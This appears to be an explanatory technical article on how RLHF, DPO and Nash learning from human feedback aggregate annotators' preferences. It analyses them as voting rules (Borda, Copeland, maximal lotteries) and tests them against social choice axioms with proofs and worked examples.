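# Testing preference-based alignment methods against the axioms of social choice theory

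## How human comparisons train a language model, and what voting theory adds

Preference-based alignment methods train a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a statistical model turns the comparisons into a numerical score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can combine its members' differing preferences into one decision, as in an election. RLHF also combines many people's judgments into a single objective, so researchers have begun to examine it as a voting rule by working out which of the theory's standard requirements, called axioms, it meets.

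### From comparisons to a reward model

A developer first pretrains a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI then trained its model GPT-3. The company hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts (the questions or instructions that a user types), and it fine-tuned the model on these examples, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The next stage used 33,000 prompts. The model generated several responses to each prompt, and a contractor ranked four to nine of them. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. The people who supply such comparisons are called annotators.

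OpenAI then trained a reward model, a function $r$ that gives each prompt $x$ and response $y$ a single number. The usual link between rewards and human choices is the Bradley-Terry (BT) model, which makes the chance of preferring $y$ to $y'$ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The developer fits $r$ by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the rewards under which the recorded choices are most probable. Where $y^+$ stands for the response that the annotator preferred and $y^-$ for the other, this amounts to minimising the logistic loss

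$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))}\Big).$$

A comparison adds little to the loss when the preferred response already has a much higher reward, and a lot when the order is wrong. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change it. If there are only two responses and a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first, the best-fitting reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A split of 60 to 40 gives $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41.

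### From the reward model to the policy

The last stage adjusts the language model itself. The technical term for it is a policy, $\pi$, because it assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses. In the notation that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, use, training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

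The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning on written examples. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Without the penalty the policy could drift to responses unlike any that the annotators compared, where the reward model is unreliable. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and a stronger pull towards high rewards. (Many papers write $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, which is $1/\beta$ here.)

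This problem has an exact solution if one may choose the probabilities freely for each prompt:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute the formula into the objective. For a single prompt, the objective becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^{*}$. Real training only approximates this optimum, typically with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, which updates the model on sampled responses.

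Because of the exponential, $\beta$ controls how strongly the trained model favors the more popular response. Suppose the base policy gives two responses equal probability and annotators split 60 to 40 between them. The odds of the more popular response under $\pi^{*}$ are then $1.5^{\beta}$. The trained model reproduces the split when $\beta = 1$, but gives the more popular response about 98% of the time when $\beta = 10$.

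Other methods change parts of this pipeline. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the closed-form solution to express the reward as $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the BT formula, so the method, DPO, can fit the policy directly to the comparisons with the logistic loss. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it keeps the BT assumption about how people choose.

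*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a method, NLHF, that replaces the score for each response with a model of the probability that people prefer one response to another. That probability is the payoff in a game between two policies. Training aims for the game's Nash equilibrium, a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time on average to those of any other policy.

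### When annotators disagree about values

Maximum likelihood has a clear justification when there is a fact to estimate. If annotators are judging which of two summaries is more accurate, a wrong label is an error, and more labels help. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs of summaries, where random labelling would give 50%. Taking the majority label of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is roughly what we would expect if the disagreements were errors, since pooling labels cancels some of them.

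Agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors was almost the same, 72.6%, on a much broader set of prompts that occasionally touched on controversial subjects. Neither an agreement rate nor the BT loss reveals why annotators disagree. Suppose a prompt asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, and 60 of 100 annotators prefer a response that argues it is. Each annotator may be unsure and choose that response six times out of ten, or 60 may hold a firm conviction and 40 the opposite one. The fitted gap is 0.41 in either case. It estimates a shared leaning if the annotators are unsure, but two opposed camps have no shared leaning, and collecting more labels only measures their split more precisely. Training on the gap then settles a conflict between people, and with $\beta = 10$ it does so almost wholly in favour of the larger camp.

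In this sense, estimation becomes aggregation. Halpern and colleagues argue that standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth, and so settle trade-offs among values without showing how. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) had made a similar complaint about pooled data in general in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. The noise model describes one decision maker with an imprecise view of their own preferences, and they call applying it to a crowd a "leap of faith". They did not reject the method, but argued that, because its statistical assumptions may fail, one should check whether it still combines preferences sensibly.

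### Profiles, majorities and cycles

Social choice theory supplies the terms for such a check. The "voters" are the annotators and the "alternatives" are the responses. In constitutional AI, where a language model compares responses against a written list of principles, the principles can be treated as the voters. A profile is the collection of all annotators' rankings of the responses to one prompt. A voting rule is a function that takes any profile and returns a collective result, such as a winner or a ranking. A majority contest compares two responses, and the one that more annotators prefer wins.

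Suppose response A argues that eating meat is wrong, B sets out both sides, and C declines to discuss the question. Three annotators rank them, best first, as A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, B, A. Response B beats A by two votes to one, and C by the same margin. A response that beats every other response in a one-to-one majority vote is a Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician the marquis de Condorcet.

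Some sets of rankings produce no response that beats every other by majority vote. If three annotators rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, and it arises even though each annotator is consistent. No set of rewards can reproduce it, because $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$ is impossible, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts this forced transitivity as the decisive disadvantage of models such as Bradley-Terry (BT). For these rankings, BT gives all three responses the same reward and predicts even odds for every pair, although the annotators split two to one on each.

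Even with the full profile in hand, reasonable rules can disagree about what the group prefers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

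The majorities form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count awards two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins. Anyone who fits a reward model to these rankings also chooses a voting rule, knowingly or not. Under idealised conditions, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses as the Borda count does.

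### Axioms and what a failed test proves

An axiom is a requirement that a rule must meet on every profile. Usually, it requires that if the profile has a certain feature, the result must have another. For example, unanimity requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the rule must rank the preferred response higher. To apply such axioms to a reward model, researchers sort the responses by reward and treat that order as the rule's output. Showing that a rule satisfies an axiom requires a proof that covers all profiles, while a single counterexample is enough to show that it fails.

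Whether a method satisfies an axiom also depends on which rewards the model can express. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that BT satisfies a version of unanimity when each response can receive any reward. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that BT can fail unanimity when the reward must be a linear function of a fixed list of numbers describing the response. The two theorems are consistent, but the claim that "RLHF satisfies unanimity" is incomplete unless it specifies the possible rewards.

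A violation result is a proof that a given method, or family of methods, breaks an axiom on some profile. An impossibility result is a proof that no method of a stated class can satisfy an axiom, or can satisfy several together. The difference affects what a developer can try next. After proving a violation result that covers BT and a wide range of other convex loss functions, Ge and colleagues tried fitting the linear reward to majority verdicts instead of individual choices. They then proved that every linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest fails unanimity on some profile, so a developer who wants unanimity has to leave that class. Ge and colleagues did so with a rule that also takes account of which preferences are unanimous.

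Both kinds of theorem concern the worst case. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, object that such guarantees ignore how real data are distributed and can rule out mechanisms that do well in practice. The objection has some merit, because a proof that a bad profile exists does not establish how often annotators produce one, which has to be measured.

### How the question arose

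The statistical approach to voting goes back to 1785, when Condorcet proposed that each vote is a noisy estimate of a true ranking and that a good rule finds the ranking most likely to be true. The axiomatic approach came to prominence in 1951, when the economist Kenneth Arrow listed conditions that a fair rule should meet and proved that only a dictatorship meets them all. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the two approaches developed in parallel until 2014, when Azari Soufiani and co-authors tested whether maximum likelihood estimators for two noise models satisfy basic axioms.

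Noothigattu and colleagues extended the check to pairwise comparisons in 2020, with applications other than language models in mind. In one, researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two kidney patients should receive a transplant, pooled the answers into a single BT model, and used the resulting ranking to help a kidney-exchange algorithm decide between patients. The paper found that fitted models of this type respect unanimous preferences and respond in the right direction to new comparisons, but do not always follow the majority.

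By then, RLHF was being used on language models, and in 2023 researchers began connecting it with social choice theory. Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF that year, and in December a workshop in Berkeley brought together social choice theorists and alignment researchers. Conitzer and colleagues' position paper came out of that workshop. Ge and colleagues, who worked on their paper from September 2023 to May 2024, listed nine independent papers on the connection that became public in those months. Three were position papers, and they said none of the technical papers took the axiomatic approach.

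Halpern and colleagues surveyed the results in June 2026. They write that social choice theory has helped researchers identify the aggregation rules inside existing methods and has supplied alternatives. They present axioms as the way to expose structural failures, which are conditions under which a method provably violates a desirable property. Much of this work comes from a small group of researchers. Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Harvard, co-wrote the 2020 paper, Ge and colleagues' paper and the survey. The survey also describes two limits of the analogy with elections. First, voters in an election rank all the candidates, whereas annotators compare a tiny sample of the responses a model could give, and the reward model has to generalise to the rest. Second, people who use the model interact with the policy rather than the reward model, and the policy can violate an axiom that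 the reward model satisfies.

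## Finding the voting rule hidden in a training method

A training method is a procedure that runs on a dataset, but an axiom applies to a function from profiles to results, so testing the method requires first writing down the function it computes. For a single prompt, the function's inputs are the share $P(y \succ z)$ of annotators who prefer response $y$ to response $z$, called a win rate, and how often each pair is compared. Both are taken to be the values an unlimited dataset would reveal. Assuming training reaches the exact optimum of its loss, the result can be either the ranking by reward or the trained policy's probabilities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's probabilities, treating a language model as a voting rule that returns a lottery over responses.

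An and Du describe loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules. For the Bradley-Terry (BT) loss, the rule is known exactly.

### Why Bradley-Terry rewards follow the Borda score

Fix a prompt and a finite set of responses. Suppose the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently from a distribution $D$, and a random annotator picks the better one. The Borda score of $y$ is the probability that this annotator prefers $y$ to a response drawn from $D$:

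$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \sum_{z} D(z)\,P(y \succ z),$$

where a comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie, $P(y \succ y) = \tfrac12$. With unlimited data, BT reward learning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big).$$

The theorem states that if every response can receive any reward and $r^*$ is a finite minimiser of this loss, then $r^*(y) > r^*(y')$ exactly when $\mathrm{Borda}(y) > \mathrm{Borda}(y')$.

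The proof, which Halpern and colleagues give in this form, starts by differentiating the loss with respect to one reward, $r(y)$. That reward appears both in the terms where $y$ wins and in the terms where it loses. The derivative of $\log\sigma(t)$ is $1-\sigma(t)$, and $P(z \succ y) = 1 - P(y \succ z)$, so the two kinds of term combine into

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\sum_z D(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y\succ z)\Big].$$

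At a minimum this is zero for every response, which gives the first-order condition

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big).$$

For fixed fitted rewards $r^*$, let $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t - r^*(z))$. The condition becomes $\mathrm{Borda}(y) = f(r^*(y))$, with the same $f$ for every response. Since $\sigma$ is strictly increasing, $f$ is too, so a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward.

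The fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate, even when it gets the win rates for individual pairs wrong. The argument doesn't require annotators to choose as the BT model assumes. Even if they have firm rankings that conflict with one another, the fitted model still orders the responses by Borda score.

The mathematics dates to 1929, when Ernst Zermelo devised the method to rate players in tournaments. *Fraction-like rates from preferential voting* (2010), which studies his method in elections, shows that choosing the candidates' strengths to match their mean ranks gives the same equations as maximum likelihood. Halpern and colleagues trace the first-order condition to Zermelo and to later rediscoveries, including Bradley and Terry's in 1952, all of which assumed that a BT model had generated the win rates. They credit Anderson and co-authors (2009) with the statement closest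 to the theorem above.

### A worked example

Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Three of the five prefer A to B, the same three prefer A to C, and all five prefer B to C. If the developer compares the three possible pairs equally often, the first-order conditions for A and B, with C's reward set to zero, are

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A) = 1.2, \qquad \sigma(r_B - r_A) + \sigma(r_B) = 1.4.$$

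Solving them numerically gives the rewards below. The Borda scores in the table leave out self-comparisons, which doesn't affect the order when all responses are equally likely to come up. The last two columns apply the closed-form policy to a base policy that gives each response probability 1/3.

| Response | Win rate against A | against B | against C | Borda score | Fitted reward | Probability, $\beta=1$ | Probability, $\beta=5$ |
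|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 | 38% | 18% |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 | 1.55 | 51% | 82% |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 0 | 11% | under 0.1% |

The model ranks B first, although three of the five annotators rank A first. It predicts that annotators prefer B to A 58% of the time, when 40% do. It also predicts that A beats C 78% of the time instead of 60%. These two errors cancel in A's average win rate, which matches the actual figure of 60%.

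The trained policy preserves this order only in each response's probability relative to the base policy. Training multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that rises with its reward, so B gets the largest factor but needn't become the most likely response. If the base policy gave A 70%, B 20% and C 10%, the trained policy at $\beta = 1$ would still give A 70% and would raise B to 27%.

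### What the theorem assumes

The loss doesn't always have a finite minimiser. If every annotator prefers one response to all the others, the loss keeps falling as that response's reward grows. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives the standard condition for a solution that is unique up to a constant, which is that the network of wins must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of observed wins leads from any response to any other. The worked example meets this condition, since some annotators prefer A to B, some B to C and some C to A. Where the condition fails, a developer can add a penalty on large rewards, such as $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$. For pairs drawn uniformly, the penalised fit always exists and still ranks by Borda score, because the penalty only adds an increasing term, proportional to $r(y)$, to the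 function $f$ in the proof.

The theorem also assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. A real reward model computes all rewards from shared parameters, so the match with Borda can fail.

The assumption that win rates are known is just as idealised. In Ouyang and colleagues' pipeline, one contractor ranked the responses to a prompt, so the data for that prompt recorded no disagreement. Annotators' conflicting preferences are combined only when the reward model generalises across similar prompts. The theorem therefore describes what reward learning would produce if that generalisation recovered the population's win rates. We can't infer from it alone how a deployed reward model ranks any particular set of responses.

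### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought the Borda result to RLHF through the idea of hidden context, which they define as any information that affects an annotator's choice but doesn't reach the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, random lapses of judgment, and the criterion behind a label, if some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. BT learning averages over hidden context by Borda score, whatever the source of that context.

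Their motivating example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal award for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of the annotators. The reward for the response that leaves out the grant is then $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ higher than the reward for the one that mentions it. The gap would be the same if the poorer students barely cared. A response's Borda score is the share of responses that an annotator ranks below it, averaged over annotators, so it depends on how many responses lie between two options in each person's ranking but not on how much that person stands to lose.

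Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem whose options are the numbers from 0 to 1. An option $a$ below 0.8 is always worth $a$. From 0.8 upwards, it is worth either $2a$ or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. The average value is therefore $a$ throughout, but the Borda score falls from about 0.9 to 0.45 at the threshold because the risky options lose to nearly everything half the time. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score, not the average value.

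They also trained reward models on a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, with some labels based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of pairs, the one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. This fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, since many ways of averaging two criteria would give a rate in between. The researchers also had to hide the context themselves, because the prompts in the original data revealed which criterion applied and the model learned to switch between them. To do this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion.

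Their remedy is to learn a distribution of values for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests hidden disagreement. When they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, the better of their two versions rated the harmful response higher in 13.4% of pairs. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model trained on the same data.

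### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

The distribution $D$ is part of the Borda score, so whoever chooses the responses to compare also influences the ranking. In the worked example, write $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$ for the chances of drawing each response. Then

$$\mathrm{Borda}(B) - \mathrm{Borda}(A) = 0.4\,d_C - 0.1\,(d_A + d_B) = 0.5\,d_C - 0.1.$$

B ranks above A if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, and below A if it makes up less. No annotator has to change their mind. B owes its lead to its unanimous victory over C, and that victory counts for less when C is rare. (For the same reason, adding near-copies of C can help B.)

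This matters when developers collect feedback in rounds. Suppose the first round draws the three responses equally often, and training at $\beta = 1$ produces the policy in the table, which gives C a probability of 11%. If the developer samples the next round's comparisons from that policy and refits the reward model on them, A ranks first.

If the developer doesn't draw the two responses independently, the Borda result can fail. Suppose annotators compare A with B and B with C equally often, but never A with C. A beats B 60% of the time, and B always beats C. B then wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so Borda ranks B above A. BT can fit each pair separately, however, and it places A above B by $\log 1.5$, with a small penalty to keep C's reward finite. The proof's final step no longer works because the responses face different opponents, so the function $f$ differs between them.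 Such sampling is plausible in practice. According to Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, annotation pipelines may oversample long or controversial outputs, and different pools of annotators may judge different pairs.

### Direct Preference Optimization

The same theorem covers DPO, because DPO's loss is the BT loss with the reward rewritten in terms of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{base}}$. If the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses, minimising over policies is equivalent to minimising over rewards, so this ratio ranks the responses by Borda score. When the pairs come from the base policy, $D$ is $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and a response's Borda score depends most on how it compares with the responses that the base policy produces most often.

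Stanford's chapter states a stronger result, that the ratio is proportional to the Borda score, but the proof supports only the claim that the two give the same order. In the worked example, A's Borda score is 86% of B's, but A's ratio is 74% of B's at $\beta = 1$ and 22% at $\beta = 5$.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers often collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. Each win rate becomes 1 or 0, so with uniform sampling a response's Borda score becomes the share of majority contests it wins. Ranking by the number of contests won is the Copeland rule. In the worked example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the order changes from B, A, C to A, B, C.

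A Condorcet winner, such as A here, never loses under majority labels, so its reward grows without limit and the BT loss has no finite minimiser. The Copeland reading therefore needs a penalty on large rewards, and the size of that penalty determines the gaps between rewards. If the loss is a sum over the three pairs, the penalty from earlier puts A about 1.8 above B at $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 3.4 above it at $\lambda = 0.01$. The ranking is the same in both cases, but policies trained on these rewards would be quite different.

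The reading also assumes that the vote reflects the whole population's majority, which small panels often miss. If a large population splits 60 to 40 between the two rankings in the example, and a random panel of three votes on each pair, the panel's majority prefers A to B with probability 0.648, and A to C with the same probability. B's Borda score is then 0.676 and A's is 0.648, so B still wins. With panels of five, A's score rises to 0.683, B's falls to 0.659, and A wins. So taking the majority of a few labels per pair can still select the Borda winner.

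Such adjustments cannot reproduce every voting rule. A dataset of anonymous comparisons gives win rates but not each annotator's full ranking, so two profiles with equal win rates must produce the same result. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this to prove that Borda is the only scoring rule (a rule that awards points by position in each ranking) that can be computed from win rates. Suppose one pair of annotators ranks the responses B, A, C and C, A, B, and another pair ranks them A, B, C and C, B, A. Every contest is a tie in both profiles, but B and C share the first places in one, and A and C share them in the other. A method trained on win rates therefore cannot reproduce plurality voting, which counts only first places.

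### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) also works from win rates, but its voting rule is the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras introduced in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn later developed. Define the majority margin as $M(y,z) = P(y\succ z) - P(z \succ y)$. A lottery $p$, meaning a probability distribution over the responses, is maximal if its expected margin is at least zero against every response:

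$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } z.$$

An equivalent definition of maximal lotteries uses a two-player game. Each player chooses a response, and the first player receives the margin from the second. The game is zero-sum and treats both players alike, so neither can guarantee more than zero on average. The maximal lotteries are the strategies that guarantee at least zero on average.

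In the worked example, $M(A,B) = 0.2$, $M(A,C) = 0.2$ and $M(B,C) = 1$. Always choosing A gives margins of 0, 0.2 and 0.2 against A, B and C, so it is a maximal lottery. Any lottery that gives B and C a combined probability $q > 0$ has an expected margin of $-0.2q$ against A, so it is not maximal. The unique maximal lottery therefore always chooses A, as it would any Condorcet winner.

When majority preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery divides the probability among the responses in it. In the earlier cycle of three annotators, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a margin of one third. The condition against A requires $p(C) \ge p(B)$, the one against B requires $p(A) \ge p(C)$, and the one against C requires $p(B) \ge p(A)$. All three hold only if each response has probability one third. If the margins are unequal, the probabilities are too. In Conitzer and colleagues' example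 with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery gives B a probability of 7/11, A 3/11 and C 1/11, so C, the Borda winner, is the least likely choice.

The payoff in NLHF's game equals one half plus half the expected margin, so the game has the same equilibria as one whose payoff is the expected margin itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this for unregularised NLHF and extend the result to annotators who like two responses equally, provided they pick between them at random.

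They also tested it by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. One simulated population had the same preference profile as the worked example, with blue, red and green in place of A, B and C. Ordinary RLHF gave nearly all the probability to red, the Borda winner, and a self-play method from the NLHF family gave nearly all of it to blue. When preferences formed a three-way cycle, the self-play method named each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour. The setting was favourable because there were only three one-word answers, the self-play method could consult a table of known preferences, and there was no penalty for moving away from the base policy. The results confirm that training can reach the predicted outcome when the theorem's conditions nearly hold.

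Deployed versions of NLHF do include the penalty, and it can change the winner. With penalty weight $\tau$ and equilibrium policy $\pi$, the first-order condition is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau},$$

where $P(y\succ\pi)$ is the probability that annotators prefer $y$ to a response drawn from $\pi$. When $\tau$ is large, $\pi$ stays close to the base policy, and $P(y\succ\pi)$ is then almost the Borda score against that policy's responses. For the worked example with a uniform base policy, B is the most likely response whenever $\tau$ exceeds about 0.43. Below that value A leads, but at $\tau = 0.1$ it still has only 64% of the probability, against 31% for B and 5% for C.

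## Choosing the axioms and stating them for rewards and policies

Bradley-Terry (BT) learning ranks responses by Borda score. To judge whether that is a good way to combine people's preferences, a researcher has to choose axioms and decide who the voters are, which output to examine and what information the rule receives. These decisions can make an otherwise compelling axiom pointless.

### Who counts as a voter

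Most research treats the annotators as the voters because training uses their comparisons, but annotators are seldom the people the model will affect. Conitzer and colleagues start from the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects, and see annotators as a sample that should represent them. An axiom about annotators protects the wider public only as far as the sample is representative.

The voters can also be organised groups. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that helps secondary school students find university courses. Its ten voters are the educational authorities, the parents' associations and eight educational institutions, and each institution wants the answers to feature its own offerings. If every voter counts equally, the institutions hold eight of the ten votes, regardless of how many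 students the authorities and parents' associations represent.

In constitutional AI, the written principles can be the voters. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as three voters, each preferring the response that better satisfies it. They argue that unanimity matters more in this setting than with many voters, because a large group rarely agrees completely. If each voter independently has a 90% chance of preferring a given response, three voters all prefer it 73% of the time, but 40 voters do so only 1.5% of the time. Violating unanimity is also harder to excuse here, because it means the reward model gives the higher score to a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

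Giving principles equal votes is harder to defend than giving people equal votes, because a constitution with three differently worded rules against harm would give harmlessness three votes. The votes also may not exist as separate data. As Conitzer and colleagues describe the original method, a language model reads a set of principles together with two responses and returns a single probability, so a tester would have to ask about each principle separately. They suggest an alternative design that would provide separate ratings, in which the system learns to rate responses by each principle and then learns how to combine the ratings.

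### Rankings, reward values or probabilities

Most proofs use only the order of the rewards, which is convenient but ignores the gaps between them. Those gaps determine how far training moves the policy. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, define unanimity with a margin $\varepsilon$. If every annotator's own reward for $y$ exceeds their reward for $z$ by more than $\varepsilon$, the learned reward for $y$ must also exceed that for $z$ by more than $\varepsilon$. The margin excludes trivial preferences, but it requires the annotators' rewards and the learned reward to share a scale. Comparisons may not be enough to determine that scale, because an annotator with a firm ranking gives the same answers whether the gaps are large or small.

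Users interact with the policy rather than the reward model, so an axiom can also apply to the policy directly. In Bachmann and colleagues' version of unanimity, a system should never give an answer if every stakeholder prefers another possible answer. A policy trained with a KL penalty nearly always violates this axiom. The closed-form solution multiplies each response's base probability by a positive factor, so any response the base policy could give remains possible.

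A requirement that every such method fails can't help a developer choose among them. A weaker version is more useful. It requires training to favour the unanimously preferred response $y$ by a larger factor than $z$:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} > \frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(z)}.$$

This holds at the exact optimum whenever $r(y) > r(z)$, so the policy has the property if the reward model does, even if $z$ is still the more common answer.

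### How much the rule knows

Social choice theorists classify rules by the information they use, following a scheme Peter Fishburn published in 1977. A C1 rule uses only the direction of each majority, which is the sign of the margin $M(y,z)$. A C2 rule also uses the size of the margins, or equivalently the win rates, but nothing else about the profile. The Copeland rule is C1, while BT learning and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) use win rates.

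Majority directions are enough to identify a Condorcet winner, but they don't distinguish 51% support from 100%. In ordinary voting, a C1 rule, which uses only these directions, can still respect unanimity. If everyone prefers $y$ to $z$, then $y$ wins every majority contest that $z$ wins, and also beats $z$, so Copeland ranks $y$ higher. This argument works only if the rule can rank the responses in any order, and a restricted reward model can't produce every ranking.

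Win rates show when a preference is unanimous, but not which preferences belong to the same person. In the earlier example, two pairs of annotators had identical win rates, but the first choices were B and C in one pair and A and C in the other. If each annotator's first choice should get half the probability, no rule that uses only win rates can produce the right policy for both pairs.

Collecting one label per person reveals the win rates if there are enough people, but it can't show whether people are indifferent or evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, a second comparison from each annotator is enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population.

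### The axioms

In the table, $r$ is the learned reward and $\pi$ the trained policy. Halpern and colleagues state unanimity for rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy state pairwise majority consistency (PMC), and Bachmann and colleagues discuss anonymity, participation and proportionality for whole AI systems. The other restatements follow the voting definitions as closely as possible.

| Axiom | In voting | For rewards or policies | Reason for wanting it |
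|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Swapping two voters' ballots leaves the result unchanged | Swapping two annotators' labels leaves $r$ and $\pi$ unchanged | Nobody's view counts for more because of who they are |
| Unanimity | If all voters prefer $y$ to $z$, $y$ ranks above $z$ | $r(y) > r(z)$; training favours $y$ by a larger factor | Overruling a consensus satisfies no voter on that pair |
| Condorcet consistency | A candidate that beats every other by majority wins | That response has the highest reward; without a KL penalty, $\pi$ always gives it | A majority would prefer it to any other winner |
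| PMC | If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns it | Sorting by $r$ gives that ranking | Majorities that fit together give no reason to overrule any of them |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The order of $y$ and $z$ depends only on how voters rank those two | Changing labels on other responses never reverses the order of $r(y)$ and $r(z)$ | A verdict on two answers shouldn't depend on opinions about a third |
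| Independence of clones | Adding a clone of one candidate doesn't affect whether another candidate wins | Adding a near-copy of $y$ barely changes the existing rewards | Language models produce many paraphrases of one answer |
| Monotonicity | Moving $y$ up a ballot, with nothing else changed, never makes $y$ lose | An extra label in favour of $y$ never lowers its place in the ranking | Approval shouldn't count against a response |
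| Participation | No voter gets a worse result by voting than by abstaining | No annotator prefers the policy trained without their labels | Giving feedback shouldn't harm the person who gives it |
| Proportionality | A group with a share $\alpha$ of the voters can decide about a share $\alpha$ of the outcomes | If a share $\alpha$ ranks $y$ first, $\pi(y) \ge \alpha$; or the group prevails on that share of prompts | A narrow majority shouldn't decide every question |
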